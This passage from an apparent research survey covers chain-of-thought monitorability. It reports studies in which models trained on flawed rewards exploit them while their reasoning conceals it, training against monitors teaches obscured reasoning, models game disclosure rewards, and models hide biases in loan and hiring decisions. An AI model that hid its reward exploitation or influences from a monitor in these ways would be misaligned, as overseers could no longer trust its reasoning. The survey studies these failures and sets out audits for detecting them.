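So the reasoning often became more informative early on, then progress slowed or stopped. How far this conflicts with Jia and colleagues' results depends on the experiment. In their arithmetic and code experiments, the shortcut itself earned reward, so training could strengthen it directly. Their mathematics experiment had no such shortcut, which makes it the closer comparison. Mathematics was also the only subject in the table where the score later fell below its early peak. Response length may also explain some of the difference. Jia and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 tokens, and when Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics, its average score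 was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192.

The two papers also differ on attention. Xiong and colleagues found that scores tended to rise when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and to fall when the answer attended more to the reasoning. The update mask pushes in the opposite direction. Their findings are only correlations between stages of training, and a model that repeats more of the prompt will mention more hints whether or not its answer depends on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They also changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the hint scores for Qwen3-4B, but for the smaller model the agreement varied by subject.

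Larger models also hide shortcuts that the reward favours. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on flawed rewards, with no cue in the prompt. One reward favoured responses that exceeded the model's word limit. The model learned to produce responses up to three times the limit, while its reasoning was still mainly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward.

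Yan and Hewitt also found a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. A language model compares responses with high and low rewards, guesses what the reward favours, and adds its guess to the training prompts. Models trained this way wrote about the real target much more often, and monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 points on average, depending on the measure. Nobody has to know the flaw in advance, but telling a model what a flawed reward favours also makes the flaw easier to exploit.

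### Rewarding the link between reasoning and answer

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do change the reward, but without naming any cue. They reward I(A; C | P), which is how much the reasoning reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the prompt. If this is zero, reading the reasoning can't help a monitor that already has the prompt. A positive value doesn't guarantee that it will help, since the reasoning may only reveal aspects of the answer that the monitor isn't looking for.

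To estimate it, they sample 16 chains of thought for each prompt and compare how well each one predicts its own answer with how well the whole group does:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer after all 16)

If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, before scaling. The reward is close to zero for generic reasoning that would fit any answer.

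The researchers tested this on three tasks with flawed rewards. In a programming task, the model could write code that passed only the visible tests. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third, the model translated theorems into the proof language Lean, where an empty statement could pass. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when training rewarded only the task score, consistent with Jia and colleagues' findings. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the reasoning more misleading on all three tasks. When the researchers combined that reward with the mutual-information reward, exploitation of the flaws disappeared from the programming task, never took hold in mathematics and became less common in Lean.

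A language-model judge also rated from 0 to 4 how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Most of the increase in the mathematics ratings came with the monitor reward, which had made the reasoning more misleading. The ratings therefore call for caution, since reasoning can evidently look more complete to a judge while becoming less honest.

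A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues saw no such gaming in their main experiments, so they trained a 120-billion-parameter model with a prompt explaining that the grader rewarded reasoning for making the answer predictable. With this prompt, 55.1% of chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. The estimated mutual information was 0.064, compared with 0.051 under the ordinary prompt. The researchers don't consider this difference meaningful, and their judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. But even unintentional copying can raise the score without revealing any more of the reasons for the answer.

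### Hiding the prompt from the answer

A stricter option is to block the direct route from question to answer when the model is in use as well. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a model to follow the reasoning it is given. Some training examples pair a question with reasoning for a different answer, some add a misleading cue but keep the reasoning and answer the same, and some omit the question. When the trained model answers, a mask stops the answer from attending to the question, though it can still attend to any answer options. The table shows how each part affected Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions.

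| | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning (higher is better) | Answer changes when another question replaces the original (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the mask, and much of it follows from the design, because a model that can't see the question has little left to base an answer on once the reasoning is removed. On true-or-false questions, where the mask has to leave the statement visible, changing the question altered the answers of two of the three models more often than before. Accuracy was about the same as with the strongest competing methods.

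The mask also doesn't limit the model to what its words express. Wang and colleagues point out that the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens can still hold information from the prompt, and the model can attend to those states when it answers. There is some evidence that models can use tokens for computation that the words don't show. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler tokens help a large Qwen3 model with four-digit multiplication, and that no single attention route accounts for the benefit.

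Removing the prompt and recomputing everything from the text of the reasoning ensures that the prompt can affect the answer only through that text. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trains models this way, rewarding reasoning that makes the correct answer likely when the model can no longer see the question. Across five tasks, accuracy was on average 3 to 4 points lower than that of similar models that could still see the question. It was 13 points lower on the exam questions in MMLU but slightly higher on ARC's science questions.

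The model could still hide information in its choice of words, much as Lei and colleagues' selector could use a highlight as a code. Viteri and colleagues checked for this by giving one model's reasoning to other models, including the much older GPT-2, and found that it helped them predict the answers too. That makes a private code unlikely. But "6 × 7 = 40" would also lead any of those models to the professor's answer, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the professor had influenced the answer.

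## Checking whether the model discloses more or has learned the test

A higher score after training can mean that a model's explanations disclose more, or only that the model has learned how to score well on the test. To find out which, an auditor needs a copy of the model from before the training and several tests that the training did not use. The first check is the easiest because it needs only the existing results.

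### What simple rules score

On a cue test, a model that mentions every cue gets a phi and a G-mean of 0, and so does a model that never mentions a cue. The G-mean is 0 because each model gets one of the two groups of cases entirely wrong. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) argue in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that nobody can trivially game phi, since a score above 0 requires information about which cues matter to the model. But when a cue recommends an answer, the model can get much of that information by comparing the recommendation with its own answer.

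Consider the rule "mention the cue whenever the answer agrees with it", with invented numbers. In 500 of 1,000 cases, the cue changed the answer to the one it recommended. In the other 500 it had no effect, but half of the answers happened to agree with it anyway. The rule gives these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 500 | 0 |
| Cue didn't change the answer | 250 | 250 |

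phi = (500 × 250 − 0 × 250) ÷ √(500 × 500 × 750 × 250) ≈ 0.58

G-mean = √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

Following this rule takes no self-knowledge, because someone who saw only the prompt and the answer could do it. A trained model therefore has to score higher than the rule does before its score counts as evidence that it can tell what influenced it.

The rule does even better when few answers agree with the cue by chance. If *a* is the share of uninfluenced answers that agree with it, and the two groups are equally large:

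phi = √((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *a*))

G-mean = √(1 − *a*)

Each opinion that Cheah and colleagues used favoured a particular answer, so the rule applies to their test. If *a* were 0.2, the rule would reach a phi of 0.82, well above their best result of 0.691. It would match that result if *a* were about 0.35. The rule would do worse wherever an opinion pushed the model to a different answer from the one it favoured. Until someone measures *a*, their opinion results are not clear evidence of self-knowledge. The rule can't explain their random-word results, because random words don't favour any answer.

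One result from Hase and Potts clearly beats the rule. On SNLI, their trained model had a false-alarm rate below 3%, while the rule's would be at least 20%. Their questions had two options, and the cue favoured the correct one 20% of the time, so at least a fifth of the model's answers would match the cue before the model saw it, whatever its accuracy. The G-mean of 81% for new cues on MMLU is less conclusive, because the rule could score up to 89% there.

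A more direct check uses only cases where the answer agrees with the cue. In half of them the cue changed the answer, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it. A model that follows the rule of mentioning the cue whenever the answer agrees with it will mention it every time and score 0, while a model that can tell the two kinds of case apart will still score above 0.

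### Cues that look different from the training cues

A model that has learned to look for a particular kind of sentence will stop disclosing when the cue takes another form. Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between random-word cues and opinion cues. Hase and Potts's training did carry over to new cues, but those were all recommendations placed in the prompt.

AI agents also read emails, notes and other documents that a tool fetches for them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models disclose what they learn from these documents. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also receives information about the user's politics. This information comes from either the user's message or a tool, and it is either a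 plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer the user's preference.

The researchers count an answer as disclosed only if the reasoning states a decision to tailor it to the preference. They don't count a chain of thought that notes the user's politics once and then argues for the same side as if independently. All 15 open-weight models disclosed less when they had to infer the preference, and less when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

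The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time, so the models had not simply missed the cues. Overall, answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases in every condition.

Prompting did not reliably help. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models. But for Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed reliance on the user's message increased, which an auditor who looked only at the gap would have mistaken for an improvement.

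Some models' chains of thought also mention being tested, including 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's when the user's message contained plain summaries. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper showed how much a program can gain by treating test inputs differently from ordinary ones, so an auditor should compare disclosure in responses with and without such mentions. When Gema and colleagues excluded the responses that mentioned a test, the gap barely changed.

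Every test of this kind still puts the cue somewhere in the model's input. Yan and Hewitt point out that a monitor can then succeed by matching the cue's wording to the reasoning. They instead train two copies of a model on identical prompts, one with the intended reward and one with a flawed reward. In one task, the models compared pairs of responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured Gemini's response over Claude's. The models trained on the flawed reward showed this bias at least 93% of the time, but the monitor scored at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

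To use this design as an audit, a developer could take a model that has learned to disclose cues and train a copy of it on a flawed reward. The copy's reasoning should reveal the preference it picks up from that reward if the model has learned to disclose influences in general. If the model has only learned to report recommendations, the copy's reasoning will discuss the quality of the two responses without mentioning the preference.

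### Cues that argue against an answer

A model that can tell what changed its answer should disclose the cue "C is wrong" about as well as "C is right". Hase and Potts's model did worse with cues against an answer, because training hardly improved its disclosure of them. The researchers also tried recommendations from unreliable sources, such as a bully, but Qwen3-235B did not treat these as strong evidence against the recommended answer.

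Cues against an answer also make it much easier to tell real self-knowledge from a rule of mentioning the cue whenever the answer agrees with it. Suppose a question has four options and the cue rejects one of them at random. Three quarters of the time, the model would have chosen one of the other options anyway, so its answer agrees with the cue without any influence. With balanced groups, the rule then reaches a phi of at most 0.38.

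### False admissions

If a model has learned to disclose more, it will admit to a cue's influence more often when the cue changed its answer, and such admissions will stay rare otherwise. If it has only learned to say that cues influence it, its admissions will rise just as much where the cue had no effect as where it changed the answer, as happened with Turpin and colleagues' model late in reinforcement learning. The auditor should measure both rates, then count the false admissions in a sample that contains cues in their natural proportions.

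An auditor should also separate explanations that say the cue changed the answer from those that deny it and those that only repeat the cue. A word search like the one Siegel and colleagues used counts even "this piece of information is irrelevant to the prediction" as a mention. A model could therefore earn full credit by writing "the professor's view did not affect my answer" when it did, which is worse for the reader than saying nothing. Siegel and colleagues tried to replace the search with a language model, but early results suggested that this could introduce its own errors.

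A model's denial that a cue influenced its answer can look false but be true, because the answer can also change by chance. When Hase and Potts sampled two answers from gpt-oss-120b to the same MMLU question without a cue, the answers differed 4% of the time. Its answer changed 16% of the time when a cue held out of training was added. In a test that samples answers at random, up to about a quarter of these apparent influences could therefore be chance. Running each prompt twice without the cue shows how often answers change by chance.

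### Length and lists of every possible factor

Longer explanations mention more of the words that influenced an answer and more of the words that didn't. Siegel and colleagues compared 31 pretrained models, which imitated explanations written by people, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Neither group was consistently more faithful, and most of the apparent difference in faithfulness came from how wordy the explanations were. On ComVE and e-SNLI, the pretrained models' explanations were shorter and mentioned fewer influential words, but also fewer irrelevant ones. On ECQA, they were longer and mentioned more of both.

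The same thing can happen when a developer trains one model. To check, the auditor can plot the curve behind F-AUROC for the model before and after training. If training only made the model wordier or terser, the new points lie on the old curve. If the explanations became more informative, the model mentions more influential cues at the same rate of needless mentions.

A model could also end every explanation with the same list, such as "my answer may reflect the professor's opinion, the order of the options or the wording of the question". A search of the explanation for any of these factors would find it, but the reader wouldn't learn which ones affected that particular answer. The auditor can remove the listed factors one at a time and count how many affect the answer, much as He and colleagues tested each behaviour that their explainer proposed. The auditor also needs to remove them all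 together, because two factors may each be enough to produce the answer, like "superb" and "great" in the film review, and then removing only one won't change it.

### Whether the answers changed instead

Training can make an explanation accurate by changing the model's behaviour to match it. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test of faithfulness, and trained three small models to favour the highest-scoring ones. This training also changed the models' answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose in every configuration, by an average of 7.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% with preference optimization. The explanations from before and after training were therefore partly for different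 answers.

The auditor should run both versions of the model on every prompt, with and without the cue, and compare the answers before looking at any explanation. The auditor should then score the explanations only on cases where neither answer changed between versions. A gain in those cases has to come from the explanations. If the gain appears only in the remaining cases, the model's answers have probably become easier to explain.

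Evaluators also need to track the share of answers that the cue influences, because a model could raise its disclosure rate by becoming more suggestible. A model that always follows the professor can always say so and be right. A simulator that sees only the answers, like Hase and Potts's, gives a further check.

### Editing the admission inside the reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so an auditor can edit it and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes "The professor favours C, so I will go with C." The auditor changes both letters to B, leaves the prompt alone and lets the model answer. If the answer becomes B, the sentence helps determine it. If the answer stays at C, either the prompt or the rest of the reasoning is determining it. Editing a sentence that shouldn't matter provides a baseline. Jia and colleagues used arithmetic problems to compare editing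 a hint in the reasoning with editing the same hint in the prompt.

An admission can be true even if it fails this check. A model could take the professor's answer directly from the prompt and also report doing so, and editing the report would not change the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't affect it. The check tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer, so it can't replace comparing answers with and without the cue.

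Passing one such test also doesn't guarantee passing others. Sun and colleagues tested models by altering the chain of thought in four ways: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols and paraphrasing it. A model passes the first three tests if its answer changes, and the last if its answer stays the same. Training on one test raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. If the training had no effect on the other tests, about 36 of the 72 scores would rise by chance. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it made the models more sensitive to any change in wording.

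Another test in the study checks whether the answer changes after the model unlearns the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training on this test raised the other scores more reliably, with improvements in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The gains were small throughout, averaging 0.02 with preference optimization. The study did not include hints, so it doesn't show that any of this training would make a model disclose that a professor's opinion influenced its answer.

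### Influences nobody thought to test

All these checks require the auditor to choose the influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate that choice for tasks with a yes-or-no decision:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups by meaning and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's responses, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
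2. For each attribute, have the language model write instructions for adding it to an input and for removing it. A judge model discards attributes whose edits would change something else too. This step removed 42% of the candidates.
3. Drop any attribute that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. Give the model both versions of many inputs and find the pairs where its decision differs. If the attribute has no systematic effect, approvals should be split about evenly between the two versions. McNemar's test measures whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. To allow for the number of attributes tested, each one has to pass a threshold of 0.05 divided by that number.
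5. Drop the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the responses in those pairs. Otherwise, add more inputs until the result is clear or the data run out.

Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

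The table shows how many of the seven tested models had each undisclosed preference, with the largest effect in percentage points.

| Attribute that raised approval | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 models (5.1) | 5 models (2.8) | 3 models (6.0) |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 5 models (5.1) | 2 models (6.0) | 4 models (5.8) |
| Minority religion | None found | 1 model (3.7) | None found |
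| Fluent Spanish | 1 model (4.0) | None found | None found |
| Proficient English | None found | 3 models (4.8) | None found |
| Formal tone | None found | 2 models (4.4) | None found |

Earlier researchers had found by hand the effects of gender and race in hiring, but the language and tone effects were new. Some of these attributes may be legitimate grounds for a decision. The method shows only that they affect the decision and that the explanations seldom cite them.

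To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases. The method found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly ignored all 40 that the model stated openly. The sizes of the real effects are less certain. A third of these effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although all passed a stricter significance test. The intervals may not account for the pairing of the inputs.

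The method is a lenient measure of disclosure. An attribute counts as disclosed even if the model cites it in only 31% of flipped decisions. Dismissing an attribute also counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes with the comment "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the method removed 10 attributes from its list because of such mentions. The method also misses any influence that the language model doesn't propose.

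Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare models before and after disclosure training, but their method could be used to do so. If training taught a model only to disclose the influence of professors and answer keys, its list of undisclosed preferences should stay about the same. If the model learned to disclose more generally, attributes should leave the list because its explanations now give them as reasons. An attribute can also leave because it no longer affects decisions, which may be good but isn't disclosure, or because the model has learned to dismiss it in every explanation. The auditor has to read some explanations to determine why an attribute left the list.

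### When training on the reasoning is likely to backfire

Developers can partly predict from the reward which result to expect. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, ask when developers can safely train on the text of a chain of thought. The title names three ways a reward for the reasoning can relate to the reward for the answer.

The earlier example of a forbidden solution illustrates all three. If the model earns more by using the solution but loses points for writing that it did, the rewards conflict, and it scores best by using the solution without saying so. Yan and Hewitt cite the paper for the finding that such a conflict can make reasoning obscure. If the model instead earns points for an accurate admission, the rewards are aligned, because it loses no points by describing what it did. A reward for writing in short sentences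 is orthogonal, since the model can earn it just as easily whether or not it used the solution. Training should therefore help in the aligned case, do harm in the conflicting case and make little difference in the orthogonal one.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing. Later training can also conflict with a reward for disclosure, for instance if a developer adds a reward model that penalizes admissions. The audit is therefore worth repeating after every later training stage, even if the disclosure reward hasn't changed.

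### How the published methods have done

The table covers four methods for training written explanations. "Not faced" means that the researchers have not reported such a test.

| Check | Hase and Potts | Cheah and colleagues | Turpin and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the rule of mentioning any cue the answer agrees with | Passed on SNLI | Not shown for opinions | Not faced | Not faced |
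| New kinds of cue | Passed for new recommendations | Mostly failed | Partly passed | Passed in mathematics |
| Cues from tools or raw documents | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
| Cues against an answer | Failed | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
| Few false admissions | Passed on SNLI | Mixed | Failed | Not faced |
| No padding or loss of content | Passed on length | No copying, but shorter | Not faced | Not faced |
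| Gain not due to changed answers | Passed with cues | Not faced | Not faced | Passed in mathematics |
| Answer follows edits to the reasoning | Not faced | Does not apply | Not faced | Partly passed |
| Influences nobody chose in advance | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
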